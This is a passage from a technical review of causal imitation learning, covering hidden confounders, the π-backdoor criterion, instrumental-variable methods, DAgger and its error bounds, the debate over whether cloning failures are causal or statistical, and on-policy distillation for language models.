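so the driver always earns 1. Putting the equation for the light into the driver's rule gives $A = X \oplus \neg(X \oplus U) = \neg U$. In the log, then, the acceleration looks like a coin toss unrelated to $X$, and $P(a \mid x) = 0.5$ for both actions. A learner that sees only $X$ must choose an action $A'$ that is independent of $U$, and its reward is

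$$Y = A' \oplus X \oplus (X \oplus U) = A' \oplus U$$

which is 1 half of the time. The four equally likely situations show why:

| Positions and speeds $X$ | Tail light $L$ | Driver's action | Reward for $A=0$ | Reward for $A=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For either value of $X$, the light is equally likely to be on or off, and the two cases require opposite actions. So every policy based on $X$ alone earns 0.5, including a perfect copy of $P(a \mid x)$.

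The learner takes each action as often as the driver did, but independently of the light. Distribution shift does not cause this failure, because there is only one decision and the learner sees the same values of $X$ as the driver did. Learning $P(a \mid do(x))$ instead would not help. If someone set the positions and speeds by hand, the driver's action would still be $\neg U$, so the interventional probability is also 0.5.

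This is a worst case because, with exclusive or, $X$ carries no information about the light. On a real highway, the speed of the front car soon drops when it brakes, so a clone would probably lose much less than half.

### When the learner can match the expert

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim ask when a causal graph guarantees that the learner can do as well as the expert. They call the expert's reward *imitable* if there is a policy $\pi$ that uses only the learner's inputs, that an engineer can compute from the distribution of the logged variables, and that satisfies

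$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = P(y)$$

in every structural causal model with the assumed graph. Here $do(\pi)$ means letting the learner's policy choose the action in place of the expert. The equation has to hold in every such model because the reward is not in the log, so the engineer cannot check which model is the true one. An imitable reward need not be a high one, since the learner only matches the expert.

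Their Theorem 1 gives a simple case in which cloning works. If the learner sees all the direct causes of the expert's action and no hidden confounder affects that action, copying $P(a \mid \text{direct causes})$ reproduces the expert's reward. The highway example does not meet this condition because the log omits the tail light, which is a direct cause of the acceleration.

The condition in Theorem 1 is sufficient but not necessary. Theorem 2 gives an exact test, the *π-backdoor criterion*. We first delete every arrow that leaves the action $A$. Any path that still connects $A$ to the reward $Y$ then reflects something other than the action's effect, such as a common cause. The criterion holds if conditioning on some set $S$ of the learner's inputs blocks all of these paths. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path usually blocks it, but conditioning on a *collider*, a common effect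 such as $C$ in $B \to C \leftarrow D$, opens a path that was blocked.

The expert's reward is imitable if and only if such a set exists, and the policy to use is $\pi(a \mid s) = P(a \mid s)$. To see why this works, compare the reward under the expert with the reward under the learner:

$$P(y) = \sum_{s,a} P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(y \mid s, do(a))$$

$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = \sum_{s,a} P(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(y \mid s, do(a))$$

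The criterion lets us replace $P(y \mid s, a)$ in the first line with $P(y \mid s, do(a))$, because once we know $s$, only the effect of the action connects $A$ to $Y$. The two lines then differ only in the policy, and setting $\pi(a \mid s) = P(a \mid s)$ makes them equal, even if the engineer doesn't know how the reward depends on the action.

In the highway graph, the path $A \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y$ remains after we delete the arrows out of $A$. Only conditioning on $L$ could block it, and the learner does not observe $L$, so the reward is not imitable. If the light influenced the driver but not the reward, there would be no arrow from $L$ to $Y$. Conditioning on $X$ would then block every path, and copying $P(a \mid x)$ would match the driver exactly. Imitability therefore depends on whether the expert's private information also affects the outcome.

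The criterion can hold even when the learner can't observe a direct cause of the expert's action. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to horns from cars behind and to the side, and a learner with no microphone. If the learner's cameras show everything that determines whether the horns sound, it can work out the driver's response from the images and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, its reward can fall to 0.5 while the driver's stays at 1.

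Giving the learner more inputs can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues added a car in the left lane whose braking, $W$, appears in the log. Both the tail light and the weather affect $W$. The weather also affects the reward, but the log omits it. In this version the light has no direct effect on the reward, so $X$ alone meets the criterion. Adding $W$ opens the path $A \leftarrow L \rightarrow W \leftarrow \text{weather} \rightarrow Y$, because $W$ is a collider. Given $X$, the human driver's action was unrelated to the weather, but a policy that uses $W$ acts differently in different weather. In a simulation built on real highway recordings, the distance between the learner's and the expert's reward distributions was 0.0018 with $X$ alone and 0.2937 with both inputs.

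If the criterion fails, imitation may still be possible, because the logged data rule out some of the models that the graph permits. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the action affects the reward through a logged variable, and a hidden confounder also links the action to the reward. In their example, the expert takes action 0 in 82% of cases and succeeds in 82% of cases overall. A clone that copies these action frequencies succeeds in only about 70%, but a policy that always takes action 0 succeeds in 82%. The engineer can find this policy by using the logged variable to calculate the effect of each action. This calculation requires a record of the reward, or of a stand-in through which the action has all of its effect on the reward.

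### Several decisions in a row

When the learner makes several decisions, an early mistake changes the situation that later actions must handle. Kumor and colleagues give an example with two coin tosses, $U_1$ and $U_2$, that are hidden from the learner. The expert's first action is $A_1 = U_1$. A signal $Z = U_1 \oplus U_2$ then appears, the expert's second action is $A_2 = Z$, and the reward is 1 whenever $A_1 \oplus A_2 = U_2$. The expert always succeeds, since $U_1 \oplus U_1 \oplus U_2 = U_2$. The learner has to guess the first action, and $Z$ does not help it choose the second, because it cannot work out $U_2$ from $Z$ without knowing $U_1$. It therefore succeeds half of the time. This example satisfies an older backdoor criterion for sequences of actions, so meeting that criterion does not guarantee imitation.

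Their replacement, the *sequential π-backdoor criterion*, works backward through the actions. It first looks for inputs that would let the learner take over the last action without changing the reward. It then redraws the graph with the learner making that decision from those inputs, and applies the same test to the action before it. In the coin example, the test fails at the first action because the hidden coin $U_1$ influences the reward through $Z$ and the second action, and the learner cannot condition on $Z$ before $Z$ exists.

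An action can also meet the sequential criterion if it no longer affects the reward once the learner controls the later actions. Suppose the first action leaves a trace, and the expert's second action responds to that trace. If the clone also responds to the trace, a mistake in its first action affects its second. If another input gives information about the same hidden cause, the clone can base its second action on that input instead, and the first mistake then has no effect on the reward. Kumor and colleagues prove that the sequential criterion is exact, like the single-action version, so if no choice of inputs meets it, no policy is guaranteed to match the expert.

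They also ran cloning in 10,000 randomly generated models for each of four graphs. In the graph where a later action can undo an earlier mistake, the average gap between the expert's and the learner's reward was 0.04% with the inputs that the criterion selects and 0.26% with all available inputs. Both gaps are small, although hidden information can ruin a clone's performance in a model designed for that purpose.

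### Mazes with hidden wind and tremors

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, July 2026) tested the criterion on much longer tasks. Simulated robots had to walk through mazes while a hidden force pushed them. For a four-legged "ant" with eight joints, the force was wind. The expert knew which way the ant was facing, but the learner had only a compass that the wind deflected. For a humanoid with 21 joints, the force was a seismic tremor, and the learner had a vibration sensor in place of the body's true velocity.

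The compass and the vibration sensor are colliders, like the left car's braking. The body's direction and the wind both affect the compass, but the compass affects nothing, so the criterion excludes it. The researchers trained two versions of each learning method, one with every input and one with only the inputs that the criterion selected. For the final test, they changed the pattern of wind or tremors.

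| Task | Steps in a successful run | Expert's success | Cloning, selected inputs | Share of expert's success | Cloning, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | about 300 | 87.6% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 0% |
| Ant, large maze | about 700 | 55.9% | 39.8% | 71.2% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | over 1,000 | 33.8% | 10.4% | 30.8% | 5.4% |

Three other imitation methods that used all the inputs also failed completely in the ant mazes, and none succeeded in more than 2.4% of runs in the medium humanoid maze. In a larger humanoid maze, the expert succeeded in only 7% of runs, so there was little successful behavior to imitate.

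Even with the right inputs, cloning did worse as the tasks became longer. Tagor and colleagues attribute this to compounding error, the buildup of small mistakes over a long run. The humanoid is also a more complicated robot, so length may not explain the whole decline. Two reinforcement-learning methods that practice in the maze held up better with the selected inputs, and one slightly beat the expert in the large ant maze.

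The zeros in the table reflect both hidden variables and a changed environment. During training, when the wind followed its original pattern, the other three methods performed about as well with all the inputs as with the selected ones, and in some cases appeared to do better with all of them. The result also depended on how strongly the wind disturbed the compass. In the medium ant maze, cloning with all inputs succeeded in 47.7% of runs at 15% of the full disturbance, in 30.6% at half, and in none at 85%. Cloning without the compass stayed between 78% and 82% throughout. A weakly disturbed compass is still useful, and at the 15% setting one of the other methods did better with it than without it.

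A one-step example separates the two effects. A traveler at a junction can take an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered one, which succeeds three times in four. Wind blows a quarter of the time, so the routes are equally good on average. The expert takes whichever it happens to be facing, which is the sheltered route two times in three. The learner has a compass that shows this direction correctly in calm weather and reverses it in wind. The most accurate prediction of the expert's choice follows the compass, but the compass misleads the learner exactly when the wind blows:

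| Policy | Success, wind 25% of the time | Success, wind 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Learner that follows the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |
| Learner that ignores it and takes the sheltered route | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Following the compass slightly hurts the learner's performance even in the original weather, because it makes the learner's choice depend on the wind, which the expert's did not. It hurts performance much more when the weather changes. Tagor and colleagues prove that giving some observations more weight in training cannot fix this, because the compass follower already makes the most likely prediction for each observation separately and so remains the best predictor under any weighting.

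### Doing without the graph

The criterion can be used only if someone supplies the causal graph. The researchers built the maze environments, so they knew which variables affected which. An engineer with recordings of real traffic would need to ask specialists or infer the graph from data, and inferring it runs into the difficulties de Haan and colleagues found. Missing a single arrow from a hidden confounder to the action can lead to the wrong set of inputs. Kumor and colleagues consider the need for a causal graph fundamental, because some knowledge of the hidden variables has to come from outside the recordings.

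Long tasks also make the calculation slow. Selecting inputs for 2,000 steps took Tagor and colleagues more than four hours, so they selected inputs for a window of a few steps and reused that selection along the whole run, which took seconds. The shortcut is valid if no hidden influence reaches further back than the window and the graph repeats over time. A persistent hidden goal would violate the first condition.

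*Instrumental variables* can correct for hidden confounders without a full graph. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of airline tickets. Ticket prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a naive analysis could conclude that higher prices increase sales. The price of fuel also affects ticket prices but is unrelated to the demand for holidays, so we can estimate how ticket price affects sales from the price changes that fuel causes. A valid instrument must be independent of the hidden confounder, must affect the input of interest, and must affect the outcome only through that input.

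Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, use the past as an instrumental variable. Their example is a pilot trying to fly a small drone straight on a windy day. The log contains the drone's actual heading, which combines the pilot's intention with the wind. The same wind has already pushed the drone off course, so the recorded position and action share a cause, and a clone may learn to turn further left when it is already on the left.

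We can see the error in a simple version of this. Let $s_t$ be the drone's distance from the line at step $t$. The pilot tries to correct half of the distance at each step, and each gust $u_t$ is independent of the others, has mean 0 and variance 1, and affects two successive actions:

$$a_t = -0.5\,s_t + u_t + u_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$$

The gust $u_{t-1}$ appears in both the current action and the previous one, which moved the drone to $s_t$. In the long run, the variance of $s_t$ is 4 and its covariance with $a_t$ is $-1$. Fitting the action to the position by squared error therefore gives a slope of $-0.25$, so the clone corrects only half as strongly as the pilot. In the same wind, its average squared distance from the line would be 8, compared with the pilot's 4. More recordings would not fix this, because the fitted slope would just get closer to $-0.25$.

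The previous position $s_{t-1}$ is independent of both gusts in the current action, but it helps predict the current position, so it can serve as the instrument. Dividing its covariance with the action by its covariance with the current position gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_t, s_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(s_t, s_{t-1})} = \frac{-1.5}{3} = -0.5$$

which is the pilot's rule. For policies that are not straight lines, Swamy and colleagues look for a function $f$ whose average prediction is right for every previous state:

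$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid s_{t-1}] = \mathbb{E}[f(s_t) \mid s_{t-1}]$$

One of the two algorithms uses a simulator to generate new current states from each previous state, which breaks the link between the state and the gust in the recorded action. The other needs only the recordings and trains the policy against a second function that searches for previous states where the policy's average error is not zero. Both compared favorably with behavioral cloning on simulated control tasks.

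These methods replace the graph with assumptions about the noise. The confounder's effect must simply add to the action, because otherwise the data give only upper and lower bounds on the expert's rule. The confounder must also be short-lived enough that whatever disturbs the current action did not affect the earlier state used as the instrument. If gusts last longer, the engineer can use a state from further back, but that state predicts the current one less well, which makes the estimate less reliable. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) allows confounders that last several steps and proposes a test for finding a valid instrument in the data.

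Instruments remove the influence of hidden noise but don't supply missing information. In the highway example, the corrected policy would still choose each action half of the time, because the learner can't see the light. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) therefore separates variables that only the expert can see from noise hidden from both. Its policy can use the history of the run, which may contain clues to what the expert saw. Its algorithm also uses histories as instruments to remove the noise's influence, and did better than earlier causal methods on simulated tasks, including robot control.

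### When a model treats its own action as evidence

A learner that remembers its past actions faces another problem, because its own actions, unlike the expert's, reveal nothing about what the expert knew. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the resulting errors *self-delusions* and illustrate them with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. The expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert was told.

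Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that someone opens. In the records, the choice of box gives away the location of the prize, so $P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1$. The model's prediction after seeing the choice is

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$$

This is correct as long as the expert is choosing. Now let the model choose. It gives each box a probability of one half, which is the best it can do, and picks one at random. If it then adds this choice to its history as if the expert had made it, it predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. A random choice carries no information about $\theta$, so the calculation should use the original probabilities:

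$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A cloned policy models only the action, but modeling the whole record would not prevent this mistake. The model in this example has learned the joint distribution of choices and contents perfectly, and $P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1$ follows from that distribution. Adding $\theta$ to the records would not be enough either, because a different causal story fits the same joint distribution, as with the dashboard lamp. The expert could choose a box first, and someone could then put the prize in it. $P(\text{prize} \mid do(a))$ would then be 1.

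With only one choice, the false certainty comes too late to matter. In a longer task it can stop the model from correcting itself. Ortega and colleagues simulate a gambler with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by three:

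$$\frac{P(\text{loss} \mid \text{machine 3 is best})}{P(\text{loss} \mid \text{another is best})} = \frac{0.25}{0.75} = \frac{1}{3}$$

But if the model treats its own play as the expert's, it also multiplies the odds by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. Overall, the odds double, so the model becomes more confident in a machine that has just lost. In one of the three runs the paper prints for this method, the model settled on a wrong machine within a few rounds and played it until the end, winning 5 times in 20. Another run also favored a wrong machine, and the third found the best one. In three runs of the corrected method, the model explored more and came to favor the best machine each time.

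The correction is to treat the model's past actions as interventions and everything it observes as ordinary evidence. The next action then comes from

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid do(a_1, \dots, a_t),\, o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

where $o_1, \dots, o_t$ are the outcomes so far. In the slot-machine example, the model updates its beliefs only on wins and losses. It can then draw a guess about the best machine from those beliefs and act as the expert would if the guess were right. This is equivalent to *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for balancing exploration and reward.

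A network can learn to do this if an expert is available during training. At each step the network predicts the expert's action and then acts. The expert, who knows $\theta$, reveals what they would have done in that situation, and the loss compares the prediction with this answer. Ortega and colleagues call this *counterfactual teaching*. It collects labels much as DAgger does, but DAgger addresses distribution shift, while counterfactual teaching addresses the bias from a hidden $\theta$. Distribution shift matters less as the learner's predictions become more accurate, but this bias remains even if the model predicts the expert's actions perfectly.

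Recorded demonstrations alone cannot provide this kind of teaching. Suppose the expert opened box 1 in a recording, but the model chooses box 2 during training. The recording does not show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 2 does not work, because the prize was probably in a different place in that recording than in the first. A larger dataset has the same problem. Ortega and colleagues considered training from recordings alone an open problem and concluded that it would require assumptions about the hidden variable.

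No delusion arises if the model can observe everything that influences both the expert's actions and the outcomes. If a label shows where the prize is, for instance, the choice of box adds no information about $\theta$, so conditioning on the choice gives the same answer as intervening. The problem is also small if the observations nearly determine the hidden variable. Suppose the label is right 90% of the time and the model opens the box it indicates. The true chance of a prize is 0.9, while a model that treats its own choice as the expert's still predicts 1, so the error is 0.1, compared with 0.5 without a label. Ortega and colleagues expect the observations in many practical tasks to be informative enough to make the effect negligible.

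## Error bounds and the argument that the failure is statistical

An older line of theory uses how often a cloned policy disagrees with the expert to bound how much worse it can perform over a long rollout. The theory doesn't address why the policy goes wrong. J. Andrew Bagnell, who helped develop it, also co-wrote the main argument that the brake-light failure is statistical and has little to do with causation.

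### From one mistake to many

Let a task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the steps of the expert's own runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved the year before:

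$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

To see where the square comes from, suppose the expert and the learner drive identical cars through the same traffic and the same chance events. Their situations stay the same until the learner first acts differently. The probability that this happens during the drive is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is $T\varepsilon$. The learner may then reach a place the expert never visited and, in the worst case, get every remaining step wrong, making at most $T$ mistakes. Multiplying this number by the probability gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

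Suppose a drive has 1,000 steps, and the learner errs once in 10,000 steps but never recovers from an error. The expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\bigl(1-(1-0.0001)^t\bigr) \approx 48$$

If errors did not lead to further errors, as in labeling photographs, the expected number would be $T\varepsilon = 0.1$. On a drive twice as long, the 0.1 doubles, but the 48 rises to about 187. The bound for the shorter drive is 100 because it is calculated as if every error happened at the start.

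The brake-light car fits this pattern. In the earlier example with a 90% accurate camera, the policy that follows the light disagrees with the expert on 5% of demonstration steps. For rollouts longer than 20 steps, $T^2\varepsilon$ exceeds $T$, so the bound guarantees nothing, and the policy does get half of its steps wrong in a rollout. The bound applies regardless of which inputs the policy relies on.

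### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, to avoid the squared term in the error bound. It starts with ordinary cloning. The learner then drives, and the expert says what they would have done in each state the learner reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the dataset, retrains on all of it, and repeats. At the end it keeps the policy that did best in validation. The expert can take some of the actions in early rounds, when a poor policy might reach irrelevant states, but the simplest version gives the learner full control after the first round and often works best.

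The guarantee for such a policy uses its error on its own rollouts. Call this $\varepsilon'$, and suppose that a single wrong action, after which the expert takes over, adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon'$$

The proof compares runs in which the learner acts first and the expert then takes over, with the switch moved one step later each time. For example, the learner controls the first 10 steps in one run and the first 11 in the next. These runs differ only in who chooses the eleventh action, so their expected costs differ by at most $u$ times the probability that the learner and expert disagree at that step. Adding up these differences over all $T$ steps gives the bound.

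If the cost counts only disagreements with the expert, $u$ is 1 and the bound is $T\varepsilon'$. If a driver needs about ten steps to get back into the lane, $u$ is about 10, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 adds at most one step's worth of cost to a 1,000-step drive. But if one wrong turn takes the car off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

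A policy's error on the learner's states can be very different from its error on the expert's states. The policy that follows the brake light has ten times as high an error on the learner's states, while the policy that follows the camera has the same error on both. Cloning measures error only on the expert's states, so it selects the brake-light policy. DAgger also collects data on the learner's states.

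Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of DAgger's policies has an error on the states it visits that is close to the lowest error any policy in the class could achieve on all the states collected. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have. In tests on a kart-racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger outperformed earlier methods. Its practical drawback is that labeling is hard for a human expert, who may have to give steering angles quickly and accurately for a car that someone else is steering.

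### The objection to the causal account

Spencer and colleagues argue that the failures de Haan and colleagues describe are ordinary distribution shift, made worse because the learner's actions feed back into its inputs. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as the confounder, but the log contains both. Spencer and colleagues use the textbook definition, under which observation and action are confounded only if $P(a \mid x)$ and $P(a \mid do(x))$ differ. They found no variable that would make the two distributions differ in de Haan's experiments, because the learner observes every variable in the graph.

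Without such a variable, cloning is *consistent*, meaning that the policy converges to the expert's with enough data. This requires that every combination of inputs occurs in the data and that the model class can represent the expert. Any failure must therefore come from limited data or a limited model class. The resulting error concentrates in particular situations. In the earlier example with a perfect camera and a lagging brake light, a network that follows only the light makes all its errors when a pedestrian appears or leaves, and in a rollout it keeps repeating the first error.

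Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the *easy* regime, the expert is *realizable*, meaning that some policy in the learner's class behaves exactly like the expert. More data and a large enough model then drive the error toward zero. In the *hard* regime, the class does not contain the expert's policy, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. The demonstrations don't show how to recover from those states, so a total error of order $T^2\varepsilon$ is unavoidable in the worst case unless the expert answers further questions.

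They call the middle case the *Goldilocks* regime and suspect that many real problems fall into it. The policy class still doesn't contain the expert's policy, but the expert visits every state the learner does, at least occasionally. If the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert, cloning falls short of the expert by at most the smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$. Their method, ALICE, needs a simulator but no further help from the expert. It runs the learner in the simulator, estimates how much more often the learner visits each state than the expert did, and weights the demonstrations accordingly.

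When the light stays on throughout a rollout, the car with the perfect camera has a clear road and the light on in half of the steps. This combination occurs in 2.5% of the demonstrations, so those demonstrations get a weight of 20. Weighting raises the error of the policy that follows the light from 0.05 to 0.50, so training now strongly favors a policy that uses the camera. If the weights are accurate, the total error over the rollout falls to order $T\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ now measured on the weighted data.

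Spencer and colleagues also tested plain cloning on standard control tasks, using 25 demonstrations from experts trained by reinforcement learning. Higher scores are better in every row:

| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with previous action as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
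| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

They conclude that these benchmarks are in the easy regime and cannot reveal the compounding errors that engineers see in real vehicles. When they repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor cloning, they got reasonable results with better optimization and different model classes. This is good evidence that some reported failures were failures of training, but weaker evidence that an extra input does no harm. Adding the previous action lowered the average score by 17% in Walker2d and 13% in Ant. The causal account predicts such drops, but scores varied so much between runs that the drops could be due to chance.

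They concede that de Haan and colleagues are right in one case: cloning can fail even with unlimited data when an unobserved variable influences both the expert's action and what the learner sees. They add that de Haan's remedy requires querying the expert, as DAgger does, though it may need fewer queries.

### Where the two accounts disagree

A defender of the causal account can accept the consistency result and still doubt that its conditions hold in practice. A competent driver may never have the brake light on without a reason to brake. Another thousand hours of competent driving would leave the same gap in the data, so calling the problem "limited data" is misleading. Even on the statistical account, identifying the dangerous inputs takes causal knowledge. The pedestrian and the brake light both predict braking well, but the learner's own actions control only the light.

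Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Both sides expect cloning to fail when the expert sees more than the learner. The causal account calls this hidden confounding, but it can also fall under the "hard" regime of Spencer and colleagues, who list partial observability among the reasons a learner may be unable to match its expert.

However, the accounts differ in a way that can be measured. Under *covariate shift*, the statistical term Spencer and colleagues use, the frequency of each observation changes but the expert's response to it does not. With a hidden confounder, the expert's response can change too. One could test for this by having the expert label the learner's rollouts and comparing those labels with the demonstrations at matching observations. For the car with the 90% camera, when the light is on and the camera reports a clear road, the share of "brake" labels would fall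 from 68% in the demonstrations to the 10% calculated earlier for a light that is stuck on. Reweighting the demonstrations cannot correct this because it leaves the 68% unchanged.

The examples from earlier sections respond differently to the three obvious remedies:

| Situation | More demonstrations | Weighted demonstrations | Expert labels on rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect camera, light shows the previous action | Helps | Helps | Helps |
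| Light comes on with the current action and always matches the pedestrian | No help | No help | Helps |
| Camera right 90% of the time, light shows the previous action | No help | No help | Helps |
| Tail light visible only to the expert | No help | No help | No help |

The first row supports Spencer and colleagues. In the second row, a policy can have zero error on the recordings and still never brake. This does not contradict the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, which assumes that the learner receives each observation before acting. Here, the recording includes an effect of the action that the policy has to predict, so the bound does not apply. In the last row, the expert's labels are as evenly split as the demonstrations were, and only a view of the tail light would help.

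### A guarantee that does not grow with the length of the task

Foster and colleagues show that the classical bound's quadratic growth with run length can be avoided without further queries to the expert, if the expert is realizable and training uses log loss. Their analysis considers whole runs instead of single steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner would choose a different action from the expert at least once during an expert's run. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$, the learner's expected reward is at most $R\rho$ below the expert's, however long the run is. For a deterministic expert, $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the learner chooses the actions, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement.

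Log loss keeps $\rho$ small. The log losses at the individual steps add up to the log loss of all the actions in a run, so training by log loss is maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution of entire runs. Standard results bound the error of such an estimate in *squared Hellinger distance*,

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_\tau \Bigl(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Bigr)^2$$

where $\tau$ ranges over possible runs. The distance is 0 if the two distributions agree and 2 if they have no run in common. For a deterministic expert, $\rho$ is at most four times this distance. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class $\Pi$ of policies and has $n$ demonstrations. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

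$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ now stands for expected reward. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner loses at most 1.4% of $R$, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

This is compatible with the classical bound. Suppose the learner departs from the expert in one run out of 100, and each run has 1,000 steps with a reward of up to 1 per step. The loss is then at most $R\rho = 10$. The error per step could be as low as 1 in 100,000, which would make $T^2\varepsilon$ also 10. Longer demonstrations contain more information about the policy, so the error per step can shrink as $T$ grows.

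The result depends on several assumptions. All steps must share one policy or one set of parameters. If each step has its own policy, the size of the class grows with $T$, and the error is again quadratic in $T$ when every step carries its own reward. If the expert is stochastic, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and a task with rewards at every step may need on the order of $T^2$ demonstrations. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert on a share $\varepsilon$ of steps, cloning by minimizing the number of errors can again lose reward on the order of $RT\varepsilon$. Log loss still has a horizon-free guarantee in that case, but only under a stricter measure of how well the class approximates the expert.

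Under the original assumptions, Foster and colleagues also prove that for some classes of policies, DAgger cannot improve on log-loss cloning, even if mistakes are easy to correct. In their experiments, the learner had the same architecture as the expert. How far the learner fell short of the expert did not grow significantly with task length in Walker2d or the Atari game *Beamrider*. The shortfall did grow when the task was to close a string of brackets in the right order, and they attribute this growth to longer strings requiring a more complex expert.

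In the dispute over causes, this strengthens Spencer and colleagues' account of the easy regime. The guarantee does not distinguish causes from nuisance variables. But it assumes that the expert's action is a function of what the learner observes, so it does not cover an expert who reacts to a tail light the learner cannot see. It can also require an enormous number of demonstrations. If every setting of a small network with a million 16-bit parameters counts as a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 million, and the bound becomes useful only at almost 90 million demonstrations. Real networks learn from far fewer, but we cannot tell from the theorem which inputs they will rely on when they do.

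### Experts outside the model class

Engineers can use language models to test the role of realizability, because they can choose an expert that the learner can or cannot represent. In this setting, cloning is called supervised fine-tuning. The interactive alternative is *on-policy distillation*, in which the student model writes a response, a teacher model computes its own probabilities for that text, and training moves the student toward the teacher. Like DAgger, it collects the expert's feedback on situations that the learner produced.

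Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, trained experts by reinforcement learning on a number puzzle and mathematical reasoning, then used them to teach copies of the models they had started from. Fine-tuning on the expert's responses matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the demonstrations came from elsewhere, such as a much larger model that solved over 95% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, fine-tuning fell well short of the expert.

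They prove that such a shortfall can occur even when there is only one decision, so that errors have no time to accumulate. Imagine a teacher that solves 99% of problems by a method the student cannot represent and 1% by a method it can. Both methods give correct answers, but only one demonstration in a hundred shows the student something it can use. More generally, let $C$ be the largest ratio between the probability that the best available student gives to a response and the probability that the expert gives to it. In the worst case, any method that learns from $N$ fixed demonstrations loses at least an amount of order

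$$\min\Bigl\{1,\; \frac{C\log|\Pi|}{N}\Bigr\}$$

Here $C$ is 100. If the expert is realizable, $C$ is 1.

On-policy distillation can avoid this problem because the teacher judges responses the student can write, but it works only if the teacher's preferences lead the student toward correct answers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where the reward is 1 if the second coordinate is not negative. The expert's points are scattered around $(-2, 2)$. A student whose center must have a first coordinate of 0 can still copy the expert's second coordinate, and it earns 0.977. A student whose center must have two equal coordinates settles at $(0, 0)$ as a compromise and earns 0.5. Neither student can represent the expert, but only the second student's limitation lowers its reward.

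The choice of teacher also mattered in practice. On the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, one 7-billion-parameter teacher raised a student's average score from 25.0% to 32.8%, while another of the same size raised it only to 27.1%.

### Experts that make mistakes

A realizable expert can still be a poor source of demonstrations if it sometimes slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model this as an expert that follows a good policy $\pi^*$ with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution $\nu$:

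$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu$$

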